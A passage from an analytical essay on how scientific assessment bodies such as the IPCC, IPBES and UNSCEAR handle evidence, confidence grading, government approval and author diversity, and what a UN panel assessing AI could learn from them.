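Brysse and colleagues think the sea-level decision is part of a pattern they call "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one. Fear of public attack has the same effect. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. A warmer late winter prevented it, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said it would issue no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

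Working in a group may strengthen the tendency. Scientific American's *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change* suggests that assessors want to appear unanimous because they worry readers will dismiss a divided report as opinion. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, told the research team that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those the IPCC published.

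Comparing forecasts with outcomes gives the argument some support. The IPCC's 2001 report projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. The panel's projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release.

Other results fit less well. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, predicted more warming than occurred, while the next three reports, taken together, were about right on temperature. The 2007 report made slightly stronger claims about hurricanes than a later group of ten specialists did. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* describes a test of the 1996 report, which projected that the sea would rise almost 8 centimetres over 30 years, compared with an actual rise of 9. The report underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets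 by more than 2 centimetres, so overestimates elsewhere must have cancelled part of that error.

The evidence that assessments are too cautious also comes mostly from the physical science volumes, and several of the comparisons use the same data. A Dutch government agency found that the summary of the 2007 volume on impacts emphasised harmful effects more than the chapters did, and the glacier claim in that volume was an overstatement. The evidence of a bias towards caution is therefore good for ice sheets but much weaker for assessments in general. Adjusting the findings of every assessment upwards would be a mistake. Assessments of AI are too recent to have a comparable record.

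### What AI assessors have to work with

Authors who used only journal papers would have little to say about the latest AI models. In the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside every reference that a for-profit AI company published or that has more than half its authors at such companies. Of the first 52 references, 33 have one. Twenty-three of the 52 are preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review. Another 16 are company documents, including system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and the safety tests the developer ran. Only ten are journal or conference papers. The other three are a textbook, a policy report and the previous edition of the Safety Report.

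The sample is not representative, because many of these references only identify the models that the opening chapter lists. Some of the preprints later passed conference review. But for a new model, the developer's own account is often the only detailed one. Outside evaluators such as METR provide a second account, usually without journal review, and the developer sometimes controls their access to the model.

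Under the IPCC's rules, assessment authors could use a system card as an industry report, provided that they examined its quality. They could check whether the test suits the claim and whether the developer describes the method, but not what the developer left out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a faulty safeguard has a 20% chance of passing any one test. If the developer runs ten independent tests, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A company that published only the passes would usually have a reassuring result to show, and a referee could examine the published test closely without finding a fault.

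The asterisks mark sources that may have a commercial interest in their results, but do not show whether that interest affected a result. The IPCC's reference lists have no such marks. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers of the 2026 report and could correct technical mistakes that outsiders would miss. Assessors, including members of the UN panel, can have interests too.

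Researchers usually guard against biased results by repeating the work, but outsiders often cannot do this. They can rerun a test on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, but for a proprietary model they depend on the access its developer allows, and the developer may change or withdraw the model. Measures that improve a test can also make it harder to repeat. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that evaluators increasingly keep their questions private so that models cannot memorise the answers, but then other researchers cannot inspect the questions either.

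### Trusted intermediaries

One proposal is to have a trusted intermediary examine companies' confidential data under agreed conditions and give assessors findings they could cite. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a need for something similar. Researchers can train a program on a model's internal activity to predict, for example, whether the model is being honest. For closed models, outsiders can assess such a program only if "trusted evaluation organizations" get deeper access. The panel also mentions anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI, for which developers have no common privacy standard.

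The IPCC's rules let any reviewer request a copy of an unpublished source, and almost anyone can become a reviewer. A company is unlikely to hand over security test results on those terms, but it might show them to an intermediary, such as a small organisation with secure facilities and a duty of confidentiality.

Assessors would then need a reason to trust the intermediary instead of the company. The intermediary should choose its questions before it sees the results, and say publicly which data a company refused to provide. The company could remove details that would help an attacker, but should have no veto over the conclusions. Anthropic's redaction of METR's evidence shows why this matters. An intermediary that is funded by fees from the companies it examines also has a conflict of interest, and one that depends on their goodwill may lose access after an unwelcome report.

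Compulsory disclosure would depend less on goodwill. Providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market will have to report serious incidents, and the OECD and MIT maintain databases of AI incidents. These sources cover harm after a system is released, but assessors also want to know about dangerous abilities before release.

### Graded confidence, step by step

Assessors can include weak evidence and grade it, rather than exclude it or present it as solid. The IPCC's 2007 report had separate scales for the state of the evidence, the authors' confidence in a finding and the likelihood of an outcome. The InterAcademy Council found that each working group used these scales differently. Footprint News reported that the council also criticised the summary on impacts for how it attached high confidence to statements. The IPCC revised its guidance later in 2010.

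The authors first state the claim precisely enough that it could turn out to be wrong. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate agreement, meaning how far the findings point the same way, as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to assign a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Likelihood is a separate judgement about probability, which they add only if they have a basis for a number. "Likely" means above 66%, "very likely" above 90% and "virtually certain" above 99%. "Unlikely" means below 33%.

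Take the claim that AI has reduced employment in the occupations most exposed to it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites two results. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in such occupations fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers. Danish data showed effects close to zero on employment, hours and wages. If these were the only studies, the grading might look like this:

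| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has reduced employment in exposed occupations across countries | Limited: two wealthy countries | Low | Low | None: no basis for a number |
| Young US workers in exposed occupations have lost ground relative to others | Limited: one study | No conflicting result | Medium, if the data are sound | None: one estimate, no probability |
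| AI caused that relative decline | Limited: other causes possible | Not established | Low | None: no basis for a number |

Low confidence in the first claim means that the evidence cannot settle it, not that it is unlikely, so a government might still prepare for job losses. The panel takes the contrast between the two countries as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That is plausible, but the American figure is for one age group, so differences in who the researchers studied could explain part of the gap. An assessor should grade the institutional explanation as a separate claim.

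With grading, the authors could have included the rough estimates for the West Antarctic ice sheet, marked as low confidence, instead of leaving them out. An AI assessment can do the same with a new preprint, and later editions can raise or lower the grade as other teams repeat the work.

Studies cited by the InterAcademy Council found that people can underestimate the chance of very probable events and overestimate that of improbable ones when probabilities are expressed only in words. Printing the percentages beside the words is a simple precaution.

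Grades also cannot make up for a source that nobody has checked. When Japan's government asked how probable the Himalayan melt was, the authors added "likely" to a forecast that started from a glacier area about 15 times too large. Selective disclosure is harder to detect. If companies withhold their worst results, the remaining studies will agree more closely than they should, and authors who follow every grading step correctly will still report too much confidence.

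## Government approval of the text

Governments must approve the summary for policymakers of an IPCC report line by line after the report's findings have been graded. Supporters argue that governments cannot easily disown a text they have approved. Critics reply that governments dilute the text before they approve it.

### How a session works

Governments met in Berlin from 7 to 12 April 2014 and approved the summary of an IPCC volume on mitigation (limiting greenhouse gas emissions). Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) counts more than 605 participants, including representatives of 107 countries. Governments had six days to approve a draft of nearly 40 pages.

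*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) describes how governments approve the text. When the chapters are complete, the IPCC sends governments a draft summary for written comment. The summary's authors revise it and bring the new version to a plenary, a meeting of all the delegations. Delegates propose changes from the floor, and the authors explain their wording or offer alternatives until nobody objects. If the plenary cannot agree on a passage, the chairs send it to a contact group, a smaller meeting of delegates and authors.

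Delegates can challenge any sentence, figure, table or footnote in the summary, but the summary must stay consistent with the underlying report, which gives the authors grounds to refuse a change. In Berlin, the United States wanted to add that gases other than carbon dioxide made up about 25% of cumulative emissions since 1970. An author objected that researchers had not calculated cumulative totals for those gases to the same degree. The delegates settled on a sentence about annual emissions instead.

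The consistency rule lets authors reject a sentence that the research does not support, but they cannot insist on keeping a supported one, because approval needs consensus and a single government can withhold it. Authors therefore often offer softer wording. The Berlin draft stated that emissions rose faster from 2000 to 2010 than in each of the previous three decades. After China, Canada, Saudi Arabia and India questioned the sentence, the plenary agreed to say instead that emissions had continued to increase since 1970, with larger absolute increases towards the end of the period. The new sentence is accurate, but a minister could easily miss that emissions had begun to rise faster.

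Other findings stayed in the text. Several developing countries wanted to delete the statement that emissions fall by 40–70% by 2050 in scenarios likely to keep warming below 2°C, because they considered it prescriptive. The delegates eventually kept the numbers and added figures for less ambitious scenarios.

### The income groups

The longest dispute in Berlin was about figures that used a World Bank classification to sort countries into four income groups. The figures supported an awkward finding, reported by Energy Daily, that countries currently classed as upper-middle-income accounted for 75% of the rise in global emissions between 2000 and 2010.

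Saudi Arabia objected to the groups, with support from India, Qatar, Egypt, Venezuela and others, according to the Center for American Progress. Governments were then negotiating the treaty they adopted in Paris in 2015, and the opponents feared that the figures would shift attention from rich countries' past emissions to their own growth. The authors replied that income was the most important determinant of emissions among the indicators they had assessed, and that four groups best showed the differences between countries. One of the scientists who co-chaired the work warned that leaving the results out would damage the IPCC's scientific credibility.

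The opponents also argued, on scientific grounds, that sorting countries by their income in a single year biases the result. If a large country moves from the lower-middle to the upper-middle group during the decade, and the authors sort countries by income at the end, all of its emissions growth counts towards the richer group. A different base year could change the result considerably. This was a reason to show a second grouping or explain the choice in a note, but hardly to remove every figure.

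A contact group argued over the figures for three days. On the last day the authors proposed four similar groups, with the word "income" only in a footnote. Several countries refused. On Friday evening the co-chair Ottmar Edenhofer told the plenary that there was no consensus, and the delegates agreed to delete the income figures and another showing emissions by region. They could not agree on new wording for the related text, so the authors proposed cutting it. One country asked to keep references to the chapters where readers could find the missing material. China, India, Saudi Arabia and others opposed this, and the delegates removed two of the references.

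The deleted paragraphs also covered emissions per person and emissions by consumption, which assign the emissions from making a product to the country that uses it. Both measures can draw attention to rich countries. In *IPCC author slams report, especially summary*, the Indian economist Shreekant Gupta complained that the approved text did not mention how unequal emissions per person are. He had been a coordinating lead author of the volume, one of the scientists in charge of a chapter.

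### Two hours on international cooperation

The section on international cooperation came up at about ten o'clock on the same Friday night. Robert Stavins, a Harvard professor who had shared the main responsibility for drafting it, writes in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014) that the co-chairs gave a contact group two hours to produce acceptable text. By his account, the group deleted almost 75% of the section, including nearly all the explanations and examples, and the plenary approved the rest at about three in the morning. Mach and colleagues, who started from an earlier draft and compared only matching paragraphs, put the cut at 66%, from 677 words to 233.

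Stavins did not blame individual delegates. Several of them, perhaps most, were also negotiators in the UN climate talks, and the IPCC was asking them to approve an evaluation of agreements they had helped to make. He called this an irreconcilable conflict of interest and urged the IPCC to direct the public to the chapters and the longer technical summary, which governments do not edit.

The three co-chairs replied in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014) that the authors had agreed to the final text, which was therefore scientifically credible, and that the full findings remained in the chapters. Both sides have a point. The co-chairs could vouch for every sentence that was left, but a reader of the summary would not know what was missing. Authors who agree to a cut at one in the morning, when the alternative may be no text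 at all, also do not necessarily consider it an improvement.

### Comparing drafts with approved summaries

Berlin was an unusually difficult session. To see how approval normally changes a summary, Mach and colleagues compared the drafts that governments received with the final versions of eight summaries from the IPCC's fourth and fifth assessments. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%. The average length rose from 5,572 words to 7,270 in the fourth assessment and from 8,309 to 10,518 in the fifth. Even the Berlin summary grew by 27%, although it lost three figures.

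The team also divided the number of words deleted by the number added. The ratio was 0.33 for the Berlin summary and 0.47 for the 2007 summary on impacts, but no higher than 0.17 for the other six. Both exceptions came from especially tense sessions. Sensitive passages usually got longer. In the 2013 summary on physical science, for example, the passage on the apparent slowdown in warming, which had attracted press coverage before the session, went from 54 words to 128.

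The researchers found 886 changes to the 2014 summary on impacts and classified each by up to two purposes. The authors made 598 of the changes before the session, largely in response to written comments, and the other 288 came during the session.

| Purpose | Share before the session | Share during the session |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Emphasis and balance | 12% | 17% |
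| Comprehensiveness, such as added examples | 8% | 15% |
| Policy relevance | 6% | 15% |

About two-thirds of the changes did not need a plenary session. The session was more useful for connecting findings to decisions, a task delegates know more about than scientists do.

The effect on readability was mixed. A standard score based on word and sentence length improved in four of the eight summaries. Most became more cohesive, with clearer links between ideas. On several measures, they were as readable as summaries by the World Bank and the US National Climate Assessment, which professional editors had worked on. However, people interviewed for the IPCC's review of its communications (IPCC, 2016) thought the science in the summaries was high quality but the writing was too complex and technical for policymakers.

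These results count against the idea that governments routinely strip summaries of their content, but they have limits. Chris Field, one of the researchers, had co-chaired the group that wrote the summary whose changes the team classified. The team's familiarity with that text helped it identify the reason for each change, but it was also judging its own work. Word counts can mislead because added text can weaken a passage. In Berlin, delegates removed "significant" from a sentence about how far ending fossil fuel subsidies could reduce emissions, then added a sentence about the limitations of the studies. Comparing drafts also cannot reveal what authors left out from the start because they expected governments to reject it.

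Governments can also influence the text through their written comments. Crippa and Bayer (2026) examined government comments on the 2022 mitigation summary in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*. Authors were more likely to accept a comment if someone on the team for that section worked in the country that sent it. This is a correlation, and the researchers do not think that governments pressure authors directly, since authors employed by governments showed no such preference. They suggest career incentives instead, such as appointments and research funding. In a survey experiment with 225 IPCC authors, the nationality of a comment made no difference. Crippa and Bayer attribute this to the artificial setting, in which each author decided alone and could not consult the full report. That may be right, but the experiment still leaves the role of career incentives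 less certain than the correlation. If the pattern is real, it favours countries with many authors, and abolishing the plenary would not remove it.

### Whether governments can disown the result

The main argument for approval is political. According to *Governmental Approval*, a study of the practice, the IPCC's chair told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of the 2007 report's contents because they had approved it. Negotiators can then cite the summary without arguing about whether its science is sound.

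Events in Berlin support this argument, but they suggest that approval commits governments only to the text left after each has removed what it cannot accept. Meena Raman (2014), in *Developing countries express reservations over IPCC Report*, describes how, at the end of the session, twelve countries, including Saudi Arabia, India and Egypt, registered reservations about the chapters and the technical summary. The countries had not negotiated these parts, which still contained the income groups. The part they had negotiated was approved by consensus.

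That commitment covers only what stays in the text, so its value depends on what was left out. In 2023 Finland wanted another IPCC summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected, and the statement did not appear in the text, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

Researchers who wrote the mitigation volume disagreed about the remedy. David Victor told National Geographic (2014) that bodies which need consensus are very bad at handling politically difficult topics, and that only small improvements were possible. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha wanted to keep government approval. SEI's *Political implications of data presentation* summarises their view that shielding the scientists from governments would make the summary less relevant to policy, and that approval distinguishes the IPCC from the many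 bodies that produce technical reports. They recommended more and earlier discussion between scientists and governments. That might have helped with the income groups, where a dispute about method came to a head with a day left.

Long sessions also affect inclusion. When a planning session in Hangzhou overran in 2025, many of the smallest delegations, mostly from small island states and the least developed countries, were absent by the time the others took the final decisions. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) also notes that the United States stayed away from an IPCC session for the first time. American governments had approved summaries for decades, but this did not commit later ones even to attend.

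Governments that control the text usually control the schedule too. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history* describes how governments could not agree on the IPCC's proposal to publish the three main volumes of its next assessment in 2028. Some of their concerns were reasonable, such as the burden on poorer countries of reviewing several reports in a row. Still, IPCC authors had to work without knowing when their report was due.

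### IPBES and UNSCEAR

*Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) compares the IPCC with two older bodies that give governments a different role. The cycle times in the table come from *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a June 2026 article by Tony Oweke for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

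| Body | Governments' role | Speed | Political standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Help set the questions, comment, approve the summary line by line | Six to seven years per cycle | Its assessments underpin the Paris Agreement |
| IPBES | Help set the questions, comment, approve the summary | About three years per cycle | An intergovernmental agreement, later recognised by the General Assembly |
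| UNSCEAR | Nominate experts, supply data and comment, but do not approve the findings | Can be slow to respond to new issues | Reports to the General Assembly; regulators use its findings to set safety standards |

IPBES is faster than the IPCC, but its process is not much simpler because member governments still approve the summaries. It also draws on Indigenous and local knowledge, which makes its assessments more inclusive and more complex. Its three-year cycle would be far too long for AI. METR estimates that the length of tasks AI systems can complete has recently been doubling every 3.6 months, a rate that would produce ten doublings in one cycle.

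Government approval of the scope is one part of the IPBES model that would transfer more easily. Governments approve the scope before the evidence cut-off, so this step delays the start of the work without making the evidence older at publication. Approval of the finished text does make the evidence older, because it comes after the cut-off. A body that wants political support while keeping its evidence as current as possible should therefore ask governments at the start what they need to know, rather than have them approve the finished text.

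UNSCEAR has kept its scientific authority for nearly seven decades without a plenary of all governments to approve its findings. Governments are still involved, since 31 states nominate the experts who represent them on the committee. Velasco and colleagues credit its standing to a narrow mandate, stable funding from the UN's regular budget and the separation of assessment from regulation. Other bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, set safety standards. But UNSCEAR's limited membership excludes most countries, and its slowness suggests that doing without government approval does not make a body fast.

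AI lacks two of the conditions that helped UNSCEAR. First, no international AI agency with established safety standards is waiting for the findings, so the people who produce an assessment have to find an audience for it. Second, states can supply data on radiation, but companies own much of the important evidence about AI. A government that wanted to help an AI assessment in the same way would often have to obtain the data first.

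### The UN's AI panel

The UN's AI panel gives governments less control over the text than the IPCC and IPBES do. The General Assembly appoints the panel's members, but no government approves what they write.

Omitting government approval would save time. For the 2021 climate volume, government comments on the final draft of the summary, last changes and approval took about 14 weeks. Adding that to a yearly report whose evidence is 2.5 months old on publication would raise the average age of the evidence when read from 8.5 months to almost 12, and the average reader would miss nearly one more doubling.

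Independence matters at least as much. The findings that failed in Berlin sorted countries into groups or judged governments' agreements. An AI assessment contains many such findings, for example about which countries control computing power. If approval required consensus, the United States or China could remove any of them. *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026), notes from a discussion of the panel, likewise treats insulation from political and commercial pressure as a condition of scientific credibility.

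Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, accepts that too much government involvement can compromise a panel's credibility, but warns that complete isolation can make its findings irrelevant to policymakers. The bloc asked for a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance, and for a larger role in nominating experts. Countries in the global North strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The dispute is partly about unequal influence, because states with few AI researchers and no large developers have few other ways to influence an assessment, while richer states can rely on their universities and companies.

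Independence from companies was less controversial, but Oweke doubts that the panel can achieve it, because four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. In the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and review. The AI panel's founding resolution does not set such rules, so its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write them without guidance from governments. Oweke concludes that the panel must earn its legitimacy by being open about how it makes these decisions, showing that it makes them independently and representing diverse perspectives in its reports.

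*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written before the General Assembly created the panel, proposed a compromise in which a council of 40 elected member states would approve the yearly report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council, or 27 members, voted to change it, and any member could add a dissenting footnote. Under this rule, the twelve countries that registered reservations in 2014 could not have deleted the income figures, though any of them on the council could have added a footnote objecting to them.

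The proposal has its own weaknesses. Fourteen states could block the whole report, and 27 could rewrite a finding against the experts' advice, which the IPCC's consistency rule forbids. Morse and colleagues argue that support from member states would bring a report more publicity and more influence on policy. That is plausible, but the IPCC's experience suggests that governments feel committed mainly to wording they accepted themselves, and a government that lost the vote would have little reason to defend the result.

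The UN panel could obtain some of the same benefits without a vote by inviting written comments from governments and publishing them with the authors' replies. Governments could comment while outside experts review the draft, so this need not delay publication. In the climate summary that Mach and colleagues analysed, most changes came at the written comment stage. To limit the favouritism that Crippa and Bayer found, the panel could give each government's comments to authors who work in other countries.

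## Who takes part, and what inclusion costs and adds

Governments can influence an assessment without approving its text, because they nominate many of its authors. The choice of participants affects what the authors know, whose research they notice and who trusts the result. Wider participation also has costs, which depend on whom a body wants to include.

### Countries, disciplines, languages and affected groups

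Governments agree the outline of each IPCC report, nominate authors and comment on drafts. Much of the cost of including countries is travel. A trust fund of voluntary contributions pays for delegates and experts from developing countries and "economies in transition", mostly formerly communist states. In October 2026 governments discussed funding two delegates from each eligible country instead of one. The secretariat estimated that this could raise the cost of finishing the current assessment by up to a quarter, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock*. The proposal failed because governments could not agree on a budget or a schedule.

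An assessment body largely decides which disciplines to include when it agrees the outline, because the chapters determine which specialists it needs. The main drawback of including more disciplines is that the assessment becomes less coherent. For example, IPCC authors who write about reducing emissions rely much less on journal articles than those who write about physical science, so the two groups can hardly judge their sources in the same way. *Participant Diversity*, a chapter on who writes for the IPCC, cites several scholars who say the panel has struggled to widen its range of disciplines and viewpoints and to recognise Indigenous knowledge.

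Including other languages and forms of knowledge matters most when authors gather evidence. A study in Portuguese, or a fishing community's memory of its catches, helps only if someone on the team can understand and judge it. Translation costs money, and checking takes longer because few reviewers can read the original. IPCC authors draft in English, and the trust fund pays to translate the finished reports into the UN's official languages. These translations help readers but come too late for people who wanted to contribute in another language.

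Affected groups and companies usually take part as reviewers. The IPCC admits non-profit organisations as observers, which can nominate authors and comment on drafts, so businesses mostly participate through associations. Involving these groups can put an assessment's independence at risk. Until 1995, environmental and industry groups could also speak during the line-by-line approval of IPCC summaries. *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, Hughes's advice for the designers of a panel on antimicrobial resistance (AMR), describes the session that led the IPCC to restrict this for both kinds of group. Participants saw the Global Climate Coalition, an American industry group, dealing with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations in ways that seemed to delay the meeting.

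### Who writes the IPCC's reports

The IPCC publishes the number and origin of the experts it selects as authors and review editors.

| Assessment | Experts selected | Countries | From developing countries and economies in transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth (2013–14) | 829 | Over 80 | 37% |
| Sixth (2021–23) | 721 | Over 90 | 44% |
| Seventh (in progress) | 664 | 111 | 51% |

The share of women among IPCC authors rose from 33% in the sixth assessment, as the IPCC counted it at selection, to 46% in the seventh. The IPCC (2025) selected the latest group from 3,771 nominees. Some single-topic reports reached a majority of women or of authors from developing countries earlier. The land report was the first IPCC report for which most authors (53%) came from developing countries. For a report on cities, due in 2027, the IPCC chose 97 experts, of whom 53% are women and 54.6% come from developing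 countries and economies in transition. Tandon (2023), in *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*, found that the shares of women and of authors from the global south had long been rising, though both groups were still in the minority.

The global south's share of authors also depends on whether one counts by citizenship or workplace. Carbon Brief's *IPCC's seventh assessment has record high representation from global south* found that half the authors are citizens of countries in the global south, but only 42% work at institutions there. Southern citizens who work in the north may know their country of origin very well, but they have the library, salary and contacts of a northern university. The United Kingdom has 59 authors and the United States 55, together about a sixth of the total.

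*(How) Does Diversity Still Matter for the IPCC?* found that the growing diversity of author teams only partly extends to senior authors, and that the working groups still differ. The researcher Esteve Corbera describes an analysis of which IPCC authors had published together. Of the 20 with the most ties to one another, 85% had worked on at least one earlier assessment and half had worked on three or more. Their best-connected institutions included Stanford University and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. Experienced authors save time because they know the procedures, but newcomers join a group whose members already know and cite each other's work.

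### Why a seat does not guarantee influence

Some of the inequality arises before authors are selected. Each government has a contact point that passes on the call for authors. Hughes cites an IPCC study of the 2007 assessment, which found that half of the contact points in developing countries submitted nominations, compared with over 90% in developed countries. Some scientists therefore sought nomination through an international organisation or another country's government.

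Selected authors work unpaid, and some get more support from their employers than others. Lead authors in rich countries often have a research assistant to compile the literature and manage the references, which lead authors elsewhere frequently lack. Some authors working on the 2014 mitigation volume had to rely on colleagues to send them journal articles, and a library service for the next assessment did not fully solve the problem. When the pandemic moved meetings online, poor internet connections cut some authors off altogether. Working in English also adds to the workload of authors who write it slowly.

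Hughes also found that some authors from developing countries drop out as the work grows, but their names stay on the chapter. Suppose a chapter has ten authors, five of them from developing countries, and two of those five stop contributing. Developing countries' published share is still 50%, but their share of active authors is three in eight, or 38%. The IPCC's figures therefore measure access better than influence.

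Governments take part unequally too. The IPCC has 195 member governments, of which about 120 attend a typical session and around 40 are active in decisions. The staff who support each working group have mostly been based at the institution of the co-chair from a developed country, and that country's government pays for them. Hughes argues that this allowed those co-chairs' scientific priorities and networks to dominate.

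Even a balanced team would mostly be assessing research from the global North. VBIO's *Climate change* reports a Carbon Brief analysis of the 100 most-cited climate papers from 2016 to 2020, which found that about 90% of their roughly 1,300 authors worked in North America, Europe or Australia, and fewer than 1% in Africa. The IPCC has responded with training, briefings for delegates and scholarships for young scientists from developing countries, funded with its Nobel Peace Prize money. These measures are slow, and a government that wants its scientists' work in the next report may prefer a later deadline.

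### The dispute over the seventh assessment

The IPCC began its seventh assessment in July 2023. In January 2024 governments agreed to publish the final synthesis in 2029 but did not agree on dates for the three main volumes, which cover physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the standoff shows that governments settled the timetable of every earlier assessment within two years, but this time they have failed to agree at six sessions in a row.

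The main disagreement is over whether all three volumes should be ready for the second global stocktake, a review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement that ends at the UN climate summit in November 2028. The European Union, small island states, Japan, most of the least developed countries and most Latin American countries want them ready by then. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya have led the calls for more time. At the session in Addis Ababa in October 2026, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus also backed publishing two of the volumes in 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026).

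*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), an account written for the advocacy group Third World Network, lists the four schedules that remained after the negotiations.

| Schedule | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal by the IPCC's co-chairs | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| Variant with all three in 2028 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |
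| Mitigation after the stocktake | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| Impacts and mitigation after the stocktake | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |

The case for 2028 is that an assessment should arrive before the decision it is meant to inform. Without the new volumes, negotiators would rely on reports from 2021 and 2022, written before the global average temperature first exceeded 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels in 2024. Bill Hare of the research institute Climate Analytics told Carbon Brief that IPCC authors attended workshops during the first stocktake and could push back when countries' arguments conflicted with the evidence. *IPCC's input into key UN climate review at risk* (Civillini, 2024) reports that the delegate from Timor-Leste asked what the reports were good for if they could not inform the stocktake. Late reports can also exclude people, because many poor countries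 have no national assessment of their own and depend on the IPCC's.

Inclusion is another argument for more time. Patricia Nying'uro, Kenya's contact point, said that the faster timetable gave developing countries too little time to do research, publish it and contribute meaningfully. Scientists in these countries face greater obstacles to publication, so an early evidence cut-off excludes more of their work. Their ministries have few people to review several long drafts at once. In Hindustan Times' *Even in the debate over the timeline of climate reports*, the IPCC author Aditi Mukherji said that much less is known about adaptation than about cutting emissions, and that rich countries do not need another report to tell them to cut emissions quickly. On that view, waiting improves the adaptation volume, which poorer countries need most, and need not delay emissions cuts in rich countries.

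The two sides also disagree about whether the 2028 schedule is rushed. Climate Analytics (2025) calculates that the whole cycle would last about six and a half years, much like the previous two. Supporters add that the pandemic delayed the sixth assessment, which also had more special reports. But the length of the cycle is a poor measure of how much time authors have. Governments agreed the outlines on 1 March 2025, according to a Climate Home News article on changemakr.asia. Under the co-chairs' proposal, the volume on impacts would follow 40 months later and the one on mitigation 42 months later. In the sixth assessment, those intervals were 53 and 55 months. The pandemic and the extra reports explain part of the difference, but the complaint that authors have less time has some basis.

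It is less clear that a later date would help these scientists. The slowest schedule adds nine months for the impacts report and ten for the mitigation report. Peer review and publication can take most of a year, so the delay might allow time to include papers that researchers in Nairobi or Dhaka have already written. But it would do little for projects that still need funding, and would not give any author a research assistant. Anjal Prakash, an IPCC author in India, told Down To Earth that the imbalance "must be fixed through real resources, not promises", and wants the reports ready for 2028.

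Zambia suggested publishing in time for the stocktake while avoiding overlapping reviews and giving developing countries more support. Guinea, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo took similar positions. But the co-chairs had planned the overlap so that reviewers could see two drafts together. Removing the overlap without moving the end date would leave authors less time to revise.

Each side suspects the other of having political motives. Lisa Schipper, an IPCC editor, says in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) that some countries are using the debate as a "stalling tactic". Ministers from 35 countries, mostly European and small-island states, criticised "entrenched interests" in a letter quoted in AFP's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026). Russia replied that linking the reports to UN negotiations could turn science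 into a tool for a climate policy others had already chosen. Saudi Arabia objected to a plan driven by the political priorities of "a select group". Kenya's representative, Joyce Kimutai, said her country's position was "absolutely not intended to frustrate the process".

Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, sees both obstruction and legitimate concerns about inclusion. That seems right, since an oil exporter can gain from delay and still be correct that reviewers in poorer countries have too much to read. At the climate summit in November 2026, the countries that favoured a slower schedule took different positions. Russia, India and Saudi Arabia opposed having the reports ready for 2028, while Kenya, with China's support, asked for more time and more resources, according to Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo* (2026). The request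 for resources is easier to reconcile with a concern for inclusion, because money would help whichever date governments choose.

The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had said that publication in 2028 would require a decision by the end of 2026. In Addis Ababa the governments agreed on neither a timetable nor a budget, and Skea suspended the session on 16 October. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting describes a "serious funding crisis". The United States, previously the biggest funder, had left the IPCC in January. In *We will keep working*, an open letter published by Schleussner (2026) after the session, nearly 120 of the 664 experts promised to carry on.

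When the session resumed online in December, governments agreed a budget for 2027 but postponed the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, called the IPCC's announcement "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work could continue only "under very difficult conditions". Under Skea's deadline, a decision in March comes too late for the stocktake. The authors are still drafting, so 2028 may remain possible in practice, but each postponement makes it harder. Because decisions require consensus, countries that want a later date can get one by not agreeing to an earlier one.

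### How the UN chose its AI panel

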